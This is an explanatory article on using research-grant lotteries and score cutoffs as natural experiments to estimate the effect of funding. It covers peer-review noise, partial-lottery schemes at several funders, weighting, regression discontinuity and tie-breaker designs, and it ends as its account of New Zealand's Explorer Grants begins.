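# Grant lotteries as natural experiments for measuring the effect of research funding

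## How grants are awarded and why their effects are hard to measure

A research grant pays upfront for work whose results nobody can yet specify. Funders would like to know, for example, whether a scientist with a grant publishes more, or stays in research longer, than the same scientist would have without it. Ordinary grant competitions make this hard to measure because funders try to pick the applicants most likely to do well, and those applicants tend to do well with or without a grant.

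Since 2013, several funders have awarded some of their grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers judged good enough to fund. The winners and losers differ only by chance, so researchers can measure the grant's effect by comparing the two groups some years later. Economists call this a natural experiment, a situation not set up for research in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who gets something, which lets researchers measure its effect.

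### An ordinary grant round

Most large funders award grants by peer review, in which other researchers judge the proposals. The system took its modern form in the United States just after the Second World War. According to Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, officials of the US Public Health Service turned wartime research contracts into grants and set up sixteen committees of scientists to judge the applications.

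The 2009 project round of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council is a good example of how such a competition runs, because the council let outsiders see the scores. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) describes the procedure. Applicants submitted 70 to 120 pages, including a nine-page research plan, and the lead researchers who answered a small survey had spent a median of 22 working days preparing their proposals. Outside experts reviewed each proposal before it went to one of 45 specialist panels of seven to 13 members. Two spokespeople who had read the proposal closely led the panel's discussion, and every member scored it. The council averaged the scores and funded the proposals above a cutoff score or rank, known as the funding line. Of the 2,705 proposals analysed, 620 (23%) won grants, with success rates ranging from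 9% to 38% across panels.

Funders vary this procedure. Most let their administrators move a few proposals up or down from the reviewers' ranking, so a proposal that scores above the funding line does not always get a grant.

### Why winners do better in any case

Azoulay and Li give the example of a scientist who wins a grant and, two years later, has trained three graduate students and published ten articles. They use it to explain that counting results cannot measure what a grant achieved, because that depends on what she would have done without it.

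Comparing winners with rejected applicants overstates the effect of a grant if reviewers tend to pick people who would have published more anyway. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 grants. Without a grant, half of them would publish ten papers each over the next five years, and the weaker half would publish six. A grant adds exactly one paper for anyone who gets it. The reviewers are good but not perfect, so 80 grants go to stronger applicants and 20 to weaker ones. The winners then average 10.2 papers and the losers 6.8. Of the 3.4-paper gap, the grant accounts for one paper and the reviewers' selection of stronger applicants accounts for the other 2.4.

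This error is selection bias, which arises here because winners would have done better than losers even without the grant. The error grows as reviewers get better at identifying strong applicants. If they had identified every one, the gap would have grown to five papers while the true effect stayed at one. If the funder had instead chosen 100 winners at random, each group would have held about 50 strong and 50 weaker applicants. Winners would have averaged nine papers and losers eight, so the gap would have equaled the true effect.

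Evaluators can try to correct the ordinary comparison by matching each winner with a loser who has a similar education, publication record and funding history. That would work in the example if these records showed which applicants were strong. But real reviewers also judge the idea in the proposal, and much of what persuades them is never recorded in a database.

### How noisy the funding line is

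Reviewers often cannot tell stronger applicants from weaker ones near the funding line, although the example assumed they could. Graves and colleagues tested how much each Australian funding decision depended on who sat on the panel. They created many substitute panels from each real one by drawing its members' scores at random with replacement, so that some members' scores counted more than once and others' not at all, and then ranked the proposals again. Of the 620 proposals that the real panels had funded, 59% fell below the funding line in some of the substitute panels. Only 255 of all 2,705 proposals, or 9%, were funded every time, and 1,662 were never funded. The other 788 were funded sometimes, including 423 that the real panels had rejected. In the least consistent panel, one proposal ranked anywhere from fifth to last.

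The 59% includes any proposal that ever lost, however rarely, so it does not follow that 59% of the grants would have gone to different applicants in a rerun. However, the substitute panels contained only people who had sat through the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two truly independent panels to disagree more than their own figures suggest. They cite one study in which fresh reviewers assessed 75 funded and 75 rejected proposals at the US National Science Foundation, and the decision changed for 25% of them. Coin tosses would have changed about half, so the reviewers detected some of the differences between proposals, but far from all.

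Swiss data suggest that panel members disagree more about middling proposals than about very good or very bad ones. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not between reviewers. It was 0.82 to 0.85 in a 2020 call for mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, where panels scored all 353 proposals. It was 0.31 to 0.50 in a fellowship scheme for young researchers, where panels set aside the clear winners and losers and discussed only the middle group. The comparison is rough because the schemes differ, but Heyard and colleagues offer the natural explanation that scores vary less for very good or very bad proposals.

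Heyard and colleagues then asked how reliable a proposal's rank is. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's habitual strictness and random error. It gives each proposal an expected rank and an interval of plausible ranks around it. If the interval includes the funding line, the scores are not enough to determine whether the proposal belongs above or below it. In the fellowship scheme's medicine panel, five proposals were clearly above the line, five were clearly below it, and four were candidates for the last two grants. The science and engineering panel also had four candidates for its last two grants, while the other three panels had a clear break at the line. These results use 50% intervals, each of which has only an even chance of containing the true rank. Heyard and colleagues say the foundation chose such narrow intervals for political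 reasons, to keep the number of doubtful cases small.

Few studies have repeated a whole panel's review, but those that did have had similar results. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels judged the same proposals and agreed only slightly, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2006 study in which the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff 9 to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it. The microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who argued for open lotteries in 2016, called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

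### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, which funders also call "partial randomisation" or a "modified lottery", reviewers first assess the applications, and a random draw then decides some or all of the awards.

1. The funder's staff reject applications that break the rules of the scheme.
2. Reviewers remove the proposals that they consider too weak to fund.
3. In some schemes they also pick out the best proposals, which get grants at once.
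4. The proposals still in contention form the draw pool, and the funder draws from it until the money or the planned number of grants runs out.

The draw itself is simple. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues report in *Research funder's handbook* that New Zealand's officials used the random-number function in Excel, the Swiss drew paper slips in capsules from a bowl, and the Volkswagen Foundation bought a bingo set online for about 50 dollars. The schemes differ much more in who enters the draw than in how the draw is done.

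| Funder and scheme | Lottery introduced | Who enters the draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health Research Council of New Zealand, Explorer Grants | 2013 | Every proposal that reviewers judge viable and potentially transformative; they do not rank them |
| Volkswagen Foundation (Germany), Experiment! | 2017; ended after the 2020 call | Every proposal that a jury finds sound, including the 15 to 20 it has already picked |
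| Austrian Science Fund, 1000 Ideas | 2019 | Sound proposals left over after a jury has picked up to 12 |
| Swiss National Science Foundation, postdoctoral fellowships and later all schemes | 2019 | Only proposals near the funding line that reviewers cannot separate |
| British Academy, Small Research Grants | 2022 | Every proposal above a quality threshold |

The resulting pools vary greatly in size. In the two Swiss pilot rounds, 12 of 296 proposals went into the draw and eight won. In Austria's first call, 31 proposals entered a draw for 12 grants. The British scheme is much larger. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 each from more than 1,200 applications. Its trial will run until 2028, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

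Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, add the European Research Council and Science Foundation Ireland to the list of funders using these schemes, but raise two objections to how the schemes choose proposals. A draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund a weaker one and pass over another that reviewers rated clearly higher. The Swiss method avoids much of that problem, but Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who believes a full statistical model of its scores, as the Swiss method assumes, can always do at least as well by choosing the proposals that are best according to the model. Uncertainty about quality therefore does not justify a draw by itself. A funder needs another reason, such as distrust of its own model, a wish to be fair, or a wish to learn the effects of its grants.

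### From breaking ties to measuring effects

Funders have mostly given the first two kinds of reason. The Volkswagen Foundation had noticed that women, young researchers and unusual topics fared badly with its jury, even when they reached the shortlist. The Swiss funder wanted a tiebreaker that would spare panels long arguments over near-identical proposals and reduce the risk of biased choices. New Zealand's council doubted that reviewers could rank risky ideas from many different fields against one another. At the British Academy, Swain (2022) stressed in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* how hard applicants and assessors found it to make time for the process.

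The idea that a draw could also measure the effect of grants predates all of these schemes. The economist Adam Jaffe proposed it eleven years before the first New Zealand draw. His *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes* (Jaffe, 2002) describes two obstacles to judging a public research programme. One is selection bias, which he called the "selectivity" problem. The other, "additivity", is whether public money adds to total research spending or merely replaces money that would have come from elsewhere. For the selectivity problem, he proposed two remedies that a funder could build into a programme from the start: allocate some grants at random, or record the reviewers' rankings and let researchers use them. The second remedy leads to studies that compare applicants just above and just below the funding line.

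In 2011, Graves and colleagues suggested that panels sort proposals into those certain to be funded, those certain to be rejected, and hard cases to be decided by lottery. This might shorten the panels' discussions. The researchers knew of no research funder that had tried it.

By 2016 a New Zealand funder was awarding grants by lottery. Adrian Barnett, who had worked on the Australian study, argued in *Funding by Lottery*, a letter to the journal *mBio*, that a funding lottery "creates a perfect randomized trial" because it gives money at random to equally worthy researchers, whose careers can then be followed (Barnett, 2016). He and his colleagues were already tracking applicants to the New Zealand scheme, but he warned that the sample was small and that meaningful differences might take at least a decade to show. To explain why so few funders had followed New Zealand, he quoted an official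 at an Australian agency, who had told his group that a lottery "would make it look like we don't know what we're doing."

Azoulay and Li widened the argument from lotteries to grant-making in general. They hold that the best way to learn what a grant does is to randomise who gets it, as medical researchers do with a new treatment. For funders unwilling to risk money on unqualified applicants, they recommend screening first and randomising among those who pass, which amounts to a partial lottery. They also list the modified lottery among possible "funding fads" that agencies should test before adopting. These positions are compatible because a lottery can answer two separate questions. Comparing applicants who won the draw with those who lost it measures the effect of the money. The Swiss foundation plans to do this by following the careers of both groups. Comparing winners of the draw with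 the jury's own choices tests the lottery as a way of selecting proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation drew as many grantees as its jury had picked, partly to make that comparison possible.

Azoulay and Li give several reasons why such studies remain scarce. The benefits of research take many years to appear. Much of the value of science comes from a few exceptional results, and an experiment needs a great many grants to detect a change in how often they occur. Officials may fear that mixed results would invite budget cuts. Funders also seldom collect information on what happened to rejected applicants, and without it even a fair lottery can't be used to measure the effect of funding.

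## What a random draw and a score cutoff each identify

Nobody can observe how a winner would have done without the grant, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other applicants. A random draw and a score cutoff can both provide suitable applicants for comparison, but they measure the effect of the grant for different groups.

### The effect of a grant in symbols

Number the applicants in the draw pool from 1 to N, and call any one of them applicant i. Yᵢ(1) is the outcome that applicant i would have with the grant, such as the number of papers published over the next five years. Yᵢ(0) is the outcome that the same person would have without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. Dᵢ records the result of the draw, and equals 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. The outcome that the evaluator sees is

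Yᵢ = Dᵢ × Yᵢ(1) + (1 − Dᵢ) × Yᵢ(0)

The second term is zero for a winner, and the first is zero for a loser. Both designs start from this equation. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a technical report from IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, explains this for school programmes.

The effect of the grant on applicant i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which nobody can calculate because one of the two numbers is always missing. But it is possible to estimate the average effect over the whole pool, written τ (the Greek letter tau):

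τ = average of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] over all N applicants in the draw pool

However a funder chooses its winners, the raw gap between winners and losers has two parts:

winners' average Y − losers' average Y = average effect on the winners + [winners' average Y(0) − losers' average Y(0)]

The part in square brackets is the selection bias. In the earlier example of 200 applicants for 100 grants, the panel's winners would have averaged 9.2 papers without their grants and the losers averaged 6.8, so the bias was 2.4 papers.

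### Why a draw gives the right answer on average

A random draw removes the bias because it gives every applicant in the pool the same chance of winning. Averaged over all possible draws, the winners' mean outcome equals the pool's mean Y(1), and the losers' mean outcome equals the pool's mean Y(0). The difference between those two means is τ.

This can be checked by hand with a pool of four applicants. Suppose A, B, C and D would publish 2, 4, 6 and 8 papers without a grant, and 3, 5, 9 and 9 with one. The grant adds three papers for C and one for each of the others, so the average effect, τ, is 1.5. If the funder draws two winners, there are six possible pairs.

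| Winners | Winners' average | Losers' average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A and D | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B and C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B and D | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| C and D | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The six gaps average exactly 1.5, although no single draw gives that figure and one makes the grant look harmful. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because it is right on average over repeated draws. Any single draw can still be far off, and only a larger pool reduces that risk. The calculation does not assume that the grant helps everyone equally or that the evaluator knows anything about the applicants.

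Comparing lottery winners with losers measures the effect of funding only if the draw decided who got the money. Proposals that a jury funds outright, as in Austria, were never at risk of losing, so they do not belong among the winners. An evaluator should also leave the Volkswagen jury's picks out of both groups because, although they went into the draw, their funding did not depend on it.

### Rounds with different odds

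Many draws are small, so evaluators often have to combine several. Pooling all the winners and all the losers can give the wrong estimate if the odds of winning differed between rounds. Suppose round A funds 10 of 20 proposals, and its winners average 11 papers and its losers 10. Round B funds 10 of 40, and its winners average 5 papers and its losers 4. The grant adds one paper in each round, but the pooled difference is 2.5 papers, because half of the winners and only a quarter of the losers come from round A, where both groups publish more.

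Pooling the two rounds gives the 20 winners an average of (10 × 11 + 10 × 5) / 20 = 8 papers and the 40 losers an average of (10 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 40 = 5.5. The gap is 2.5 papers, although the true effect is 1. Each draw was fair, but pooling brings back selection bias because Round A attracted people who publish more and supplied half of the winners but only a quarter of the losers.

The simplest correction is to calculate the gap within each round and then average the gaps, weighting each round by the size of its draw pool:

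τ = (20 × 1 + 40 × 1) / 60 = 1

An equivalent method weights each person instead. Let pᵢ be applicant i's chance of winning, which is 0.5 in round A and 0.25 in round B. Each winner counts 1/pᵢ times and each loser counts 1/(1 − pᵢ) times:

estimate of τ = (1/N) × sum over all applicants of [Dᵢ × Yᵢ / pᵢ − (1 − Dᵢ) × Yᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

Each round B winner counts four times because four applicants competed for each grant. Each round B loser counts one and a third times, and everyone in round A counts twice. The winners' weighted average is (10 × 2 × 11 + 10 × 4 × 5) / 60 = 7 papers. The losers' weighted average is 6, so the gap is 1 paper.

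If the effect differs between rounds, the estimate depends on how the rounds are weighted. Weighting by size gives τ as defined above, the average effect over everyone in the two pools. An ordinary regression with a separate baseline for each round weights each one by its size times p × (1 − p), which favours rounds where the odds were close to even. In this example, round A would get 40% of the weight instead of 33%. If the grant added two papers in round A and half a paper in round B, the average effect would be 1.0 when weighted by size and 1.1 in the regression. The regression gives more precise estimates, but of a slightly different average.

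### Lotteries with unequal odds

The same weights work when proposals in a single draw have different chances. Funders now give every proposal in the pool the same chance, but statisticians have suggested unequal chances. Goldberg and colleagues propose a method called MERIT, which starts with a range of plausible quality for each proposal and makes no assumption about which values in the range are likely. It then chooses the chances pᵢ, which add up to the number of grants, to maximize the expected number of truly top-ranked proposals selected in the worst case that the ranges allow.

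MERIT can give proposals very different chances of selection. Goldberg and colleagues simulated a lottery for prominent talk slots at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, using review scores from 2024. With one way of setting the ranges, MERIT's chances ran from 0.16 to 0.83, while the Swiss method gave every paper in its draw a chance of 0.20. But on the Swiss foundation's own scores from 2020, MERIT drew lots for only about 3% of the proposals, each with a chance of 0.5. How much the chances vary therefore depends on how much the reviewers' scores overlap.

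Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) point out in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that existing lotteries move the arbitrary cutoff but don't remove it. A proposal just under the lower threshold has no chance, while one just over it has the same chance as every other proposal in the draw. In scores from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, they found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance by more than 0.3. Under their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, the chance rises linearly with the score, from 0 at one score to 1 at a higher one. In their example, four proposals compete for two grants and get chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

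Such a lottery is fairer to proposals near the thresholds, but a naive comparison of its winners and losers is biased. Suppose a funder gives the 100 stronger applicants in the earlier example a chance of 0.8 and the 100 weaker ones a chance of 0.2. About 80 of the stronger and 20 of the weaker applicants win. The winners average 10.2 papers and the losers 6.8, the same as when a panel chose the winners. The gap is 3.4 papers, although the grant adds only one.

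The funder set the chances of 0.8 and 0.2, so an evaluator can correct for them. With the weights above, the winners average 9 papers and the losers 8, a gap of 1. A panel's decisions can't be corrected this way because nobody knows what chance the panel gave each applicant. A funder that uses unequal chances therefore has to record each proposal's chance so that the evaluator can remove the bias.

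Proposals with a very high or very low chance of winning can also make the estimate unstable. A winner whose chance was 0.05 counts 20 times, so one unusually productive person can swing the result. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) mentions a common rule of thumb, leaving out anyone whose chance was below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the estimate then covers only the remaining applicants. Proposals with a chance of 0 or 1 drop out in any case, because they have no counterpart in the other group.

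The way the funder draws the winners also affects how to calculate the uncertainty of the estimate. Goldberg and colleagues suggest systematic sampling, which needs only one random number. The funder lays the proposals end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its chance of winning. It then picks a random point in the first unit of the line, and the proposals at that point and at every whole unit after it win. Two neighbours whose chances add up to less than 1 can never both win, so the usual formulas for uncertainty do not strictly apply. An evaluator can instead simulate the draw thousands of times, holding everyone's outcome fixed, to see how large a gap between winners and losers would arise by luck if the grant had no effect.

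### What a score cutoff identifies

Most funders hold no lottery, but many keep scores. Let xᵢ be applicant i's score and c the funding line, so that everyone with a score of c or more gets a grant. Nobody above the line goes without a grant and nobody below it gets one, so no two people with the same score ever have different results. The regression discontinuity method compares people whose scores are almost the same instead. Its estimate is the size of the jump in outcomes at the line:

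τ꜀ = (average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c)

More exactly, each term is the limit of the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from one side.

This jump equals the average effect of the grant on applicants at the cutoff if the average Y(1) and the average Y(0) both change smoothly with the score at c, a condition economists call continuity. Applicants with better scores may well publish more, but under this condition average output would not jump at c if no one received a grant.

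Continuity can fail in two main ways. Something else may change at the same score, for example if a university promotes anyone who clears the line. Panel members who know roughly where the line will fall may also manipulate the scores, raising a favoured applicant's just enough to clear it. Evaluators look for a pile-up of applicants just above the line to detect manipulation. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes software for this test. The test cannot work if the funder has kept only ranks, because each rank holds one proposal whether or not the panel manipulated the scores. Evaluators can also check whether anything fixed before the decision, such as earlier publications, jumps at the line, since the grant could not have caused that jump.

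A lottery is a special case of regression discontinuity. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* describes a trial in which each patient gets a random number between 0 and 10, and those with 5 or more get the treatment. The paper notes that continuity is guaranteed in this trial because a random number has nothing to do with a patient's health. For the same reason, comparing treated and untreated patients gives the average effect for everyone in the trial, not just for those with numbers near 5.

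With real scores, a cutoff study estimates the effect of funding only for applicants near the line. IES notes that this is the right group for judging a small expansion of a programme, because the next people to benefit would be those who just missed out. The estimate gives little information about the applicants reviewers rated highest. A lottery among all fundable proposals, such as the British Academy's, gives the average effect for a wider group. The Swiss lottery covers only proposals near the line, so it measures the effect on much the same people as a cutoff study would.

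### How far from the line to look

Few applicants score very close to the cutoff, so evaluators must also include some further away. The distance they allow on each side is the bandwidth, usually written h. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is 60, and applicants publish 2 + 0.1 × score papers without a grant and one more with it. Winners within ten points of the cutoff then average 9.5 papers, and losers within ten points average 7.5. This gap of two papers is double the true effect because the winners also had higher scores. Within two points of the cutoff, the gap shrinks to 1.2, but only about 40 of every 1,000 applicants remain to compare.

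Evaluators reduce this bias by fitting a straight line to the outcomes on each side, using only applicants within the bandwidth h, and measuring the gap between the two lines at c. In the example, outcomes rise in a straight line, so the fitted lines reach 9 and 8 papers at a score of 60 and give the right answer at any bandwidth. If outcomes curve, the fitted lines miss the true values at c, and the error grows roughly with the square of h. Halving the bandwidth cuts this error to about a quarter but leaves half as many applicants, which about doubles the variance of the estimate. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) recommends straight lines over more flexible curves because the curves are unreliable at the edge of the data, where the estimate is needed.

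Standard software picks the bandwidth that best balances bias and variance. According to Kluger and Owen, this bandwidth shrinks in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of subjects, so a study would need 32 times as many applicants to halve it. In practice, most cutoff studies compare people whose scores differ noticeably and rely on the fitted lines to adjust for the difference.

Some researchers treat everyone in a narrow window around the cutoff as if a lottery had decided who was funded, without fitting lines on either side. This requires outcomes to be unrelated to scores within the window, a much stronger assumption than continuity. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) says this assumption is often unrealistic and instead uses the error in the scores. If an evaluator knows how noisy the reviewers' scores are, the noise acts as a kind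 of lottery among applicants of equal underlying quality.

### When officials fund out of order

The formula for τ꜀ assumes that everyone above the line gets a grant and nobody below it does. That assumption fails when officials skip a proposal above the line or fund one below it. If an evaluator then compares funded and unfunded applicants near the line, selection bias returns, because the officials may have made exceptions for the applicants they thought most promising.

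The solution is to keep comparing the two sides of the line, whoever got the money, and then to adjust for how much the line mattered:

τ_F = (jump in average outcome at c) / (jump in share of applicants funded at c)

Economists call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity, and τ_F is its estimate. It uses the applicant's side of the line as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether a person gets a grant but has no other influence on the outcome. Suppose officials fund 90% of applicants just above the line and 15% of those just below, and output jumps by 0.6 papers at the line. Crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 75 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 papers.

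Beyond continuity, this estimate requires that clearing the cutoff affect output only through the grant and that a better score never make anyone less likely to get one. The effect then applies only to applicants near the cutoff whose funding depended on which side they fell. It excludes applicants whom officials would have funded even if they had missed the cutoff, who may be the most interesting cases.

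Officials' discretion also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.75 makes the uncertainty a third larger, and a study would need about 1.8 times as many applicants to make up for that. If crossing the line raised the chance of a grant by only 50 percentage points, the study would need four times as many.

Lotteries, like score cutoffs, can need an adjustment because some winners decline the grant and some losers win one in the next round. An evaluator should still compare people by the result of the first draw, then divide the difference in average outcomes by the difference in the share who received a grant.

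### How many more applicants a cutoff study needs

Even when its assumptions hold, a cutoff study is less precise than a lottery of the same size. Goldberger (1972), in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, analysed a school programme that goes to the half of pupils with the lowest test scores. He found that the sampling variance of the estimates is π/(π − 2), or about 2.75, times as large as it would be if the school had picked pupils at random, so the cutoff study needs about 2.75 times as many pupils for the same precision.

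A score cutoff estimates the effect of a treatment less precisely than a lottery of the same size. People with high scores get one treatment and people with low scores get the other, so the data contain little information to separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the score. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and getting the treatment. When scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle, r² is 2/π, or about 0.64, and the factor is about 2.75, which is Goldberger's figure. When scores are spread evenly, r² is 0.75 and the factor is 4, which matches a result by Jacob and colleagues that Kluger and Owen cite. In a lottery with equal odds, r is zero on average, so there is no such increase.

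Grant competitions usually fund well under half of their applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and 20% of applicants are funded, the same formula gives a factor of about 2 relative to a lottery that also funds 20%.

Later work on education programmes produced similar or larger figures. Schochet (2009), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, the journal version of the IES report, concluded that cutoff studies typically need three to four times as many subjects as a randomised trial when whole schools or classes get the programme together. In one design from the IES report, a cutoff study needed 45 schools and a randomised trial needed 16. These calculations use subjects at every score, which assumes that a straight line fits outcomes across the whole range. Evaluators who don't trust that assumption have to use only subjects who scored near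 the cutoff, and so lose most of their data. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, from the research firm Mathematica, applied this restriction to data from four published education studies and found that the multiple rose to between 9 and 17.

None of these figures comes from research grants, and the penalty for a particular funder depends on how its scores are spread and how closely they track later output. But cutoff studies have far more data. A large agency may have decades of scores for thousands of applicants, while most lotteries so far have involved a few dozen proposals at a time.

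### Partial lotteries as a mix of the two designs

A partial lottery with some outright winners has a cutoff at each end of the draw pool and a randomised trial in the middle. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Kluger and Owen trace it to a 1969 paper by Campbell that used lots only to separate people with identical scores. In 1975 Boruch extended the draw to scores so close that the difference between them was essentially arbitrary.

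A wider lottery band gives a more precise estimate of the effect of funding. Suppose scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the funder can pay for half the proposals, and it draws lots among those scoring between −Δ and Δ. In *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), Δ = 0 is a pure cutoff and Δ = 1 is a full lottery. Kluger and Owen give the variance of the estimated effect as proportional to 1 / [1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)]. A lottery among the middle half of proposals (Δ = 0.5) cuts the variance by 57% compared with a cutoff, and a full lottery cuts it by 75%.

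Randomising reduces the total benefit of the grants if the applicants with the best scores would also gain the most, because the funder then passes over some of them. This loss is proportional to Δ², so it is only a quarter as large for a lottery among the middle half as for a full one. A funder can therefore get most of the statistical benefit from a band of moderate width. The formula for the loss also assumes a straight-line model. Kluger and Owen dropped that assumption and looked only at the effect at a single score. They found that a cutoff study needs about 2.8 times as many subjects as a tie-breaker design to estimate that effect equally well. The tie-breaker design also estimates the effect at every other score inside the band, which a cutoff cannot do.

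Odds that rise gradually with the score, as in the Clipped Linear Lottery, do not seem to make the measurement more precise. Owen and Varian found no gain from them when scores are spread symmetrically around the cutoff and half the subjects get the treatment. In *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022), Li and Owen looked for the best odds for any spread of scores and any share of winners. According to Kluger and Owen's summary of that work, if a better score must never lower the odds, the best design needs only two different probabilities of winning. A funder might still prefer gradual odds because they are fairer, and an evaluator can work with them.

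### What both designs leave out

Yᵢ(0) is the outcome of someone who did not get this particular grant but may have found another. Suppose a grant adds three papers compared with no funding, and 40% of losers find an equivalent grant elsewhere while no winners do. Winners will then publish 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 more papers than losers on average. The effect of this funder's offer is 1.8 papers, and the effect of having a grant is 3.

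Dropping the losers who found other money makes the estimate worse. If they were the stronger applicants, as seems likely, only weaker people are left to compare with the winners. Suppose a grant adds three papers and that, without one, 40% of each group would publish ten papers and the rest six. Dropping the stronger 40% of losers would leave a gap of 4.6 papers, well above either correct answer. It is better to keep everyone and divide, as with the fuzzy cutoff. The gap of 1.8 papers between all winners and all losers, divided by the gap of 60 percentage points in who had a grant, gives three papers. This requires the other grants to be as useful as the one in question, and the evaluator to find out who got them. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, argue that a trial's designers should decide in advance how to treat people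 who get money elsewhere or change careers, because the choice alters what the result means.

Winners may also receive more funding later, because a first grant makes a second easier to get. This later funding is part of the grant's effect, so an evaluator measuring the full effect should not control for it.

Rejection can also harm a researcher's output. For example, a researcher might publish eight papers without applying, seven after a rejection and nine with the grant. The gap between winning and losing is then two papers, but the grant adds only one compared with not applying. Neither design can separate the benefit of the grant from the harm of rejection, because everyone in the comparison applied. The harm may also be smaller in a lottery, where losers know that chance decided, than in a competition where a panel scored them below the cutoff, so the same grant could produce different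 gaps under the two designs.

The notation also assumes that an applicant's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets a grant. But researchers read each other's work and sometimes race for the same result. If a winner publishes a method that a loser then uses, the loser's output rises, and the gap between winners and losers understates the grant's benefit. If a winner publishes first on a question that a loser was about to answer, the gap widens, though science as a whole may have got the answer only a few months sooner. Randomising individual applicants cannot reveal these effects. To measure them, a funder would have to allocate extra money by lottery among whole research fields, which would give a much smaller sample because there are far fewer fields than researchers.

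Neither design estimates the effect of funding on people who did not apply, or whose proposals reviewers placed well below the funding line. Introducing a lottery may also change who applies, for instance by attracting people who expect panels to dislike their ideas. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying results from one funder's scheme to another, even when the typical applicants look alike, because the funders draw on different pools of people.

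### Randomising grants and randomising the way of choosing

Measuring the effect of a grant requires a different experiment from measuring the merits of a lottery as a way of choosing projects, though people often confuse the two.

| | What does a grant do? | Does a lottery choose better than a panel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What chance decides | Which fundable proposals get money | Whether a panel or a lottery chooses among a set of proposals |
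| Whom to compare | Winners and losers of the same draw | Applicants under the panel and applicants under the lottery |
| What the result shows | Average of Y(1) − Y(0) in the draw pool | Which method gets more from the same budget |

To compare a lottery with a panel, a funder has to randomly assign proposals, or whole calls for proposals, to one or the other.

Comparing only the funded projects can give the wrong answer about whether a panel or a lottery adds more research. Suppose a grant does nothing for strong applicants, who would publish ten papers anyway, and adds two papers for weaker ones, who would otherwise publish six. If a panel gives 80 of its 100 grants to strong applicants, its winners average 9.6 papers. If a lottery gives 50 grants to each group, its winners average 9. The panel's average is higher because it funded more strong applicants, whose papers didn't depend on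 the grants, but its grants added 40 papers and the lottery's added 100.

A funder can avoid this by comparing everyone who applied under each method, including unfunded applicants. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike at the start, so any lasting difference in their total output comes from how the method distributed the money. In the example, all 200 applicants would average 8.2 papers under the panel and 8.5 under the lottery. However, including unfunded applicants dilutes the difference, so the study needs more people to detect it.

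The alternative is to measure something that would rarely exist without the grant. Stafford and colleagues sketch such a trial for a British programme that funds assessments of medical treatments. Proposals that outside reviewers rate fundable would go either to the usual committee or straight to a lottery. The outcome would be the health benefit per pound spent from the treatments that each set of projects helped to get approved. Comparing only funded projects is reasonable if few of these assessments would have gone ahead without the programme.

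Such a trial would be slow and would include few projects. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call that attracts 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and funds 10% of them. A study of how a lottery affects who applies would have 300 investigators, and a study of the burden of reviewing would have 400 reviews, but a study of how productive the funded projects are would have only ten projects.

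## Trials in which research money was drawn by lot

As of December 2026, only one science-grant lottery, the Explorer Grant scheme of the Health Research Council of New Zealand, appears to have led to a completed study of what its winners and losers did afterwards. The study came out in 2024. Researchers have also followed two lotteries that gave small firms vouchers, a Dutch one for buying research and a British one for buying creative services. In those trials, researchers could first check whether a firm went ahead with a project at all, a simpler question than how much a scientist publishes.

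### The New Zealand draws

The council's other schemes ask for a clear rationale and supporting data, so it created Explorer Grants for early ideas that those schemes are not designed to support. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the council awards them. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years, and the scheme takes about 2% of the council's annual funding. Applicants submit an anonymous six-page proposal, which goes to one of four panels, two for biomedical research and one each for clinical and public health research.

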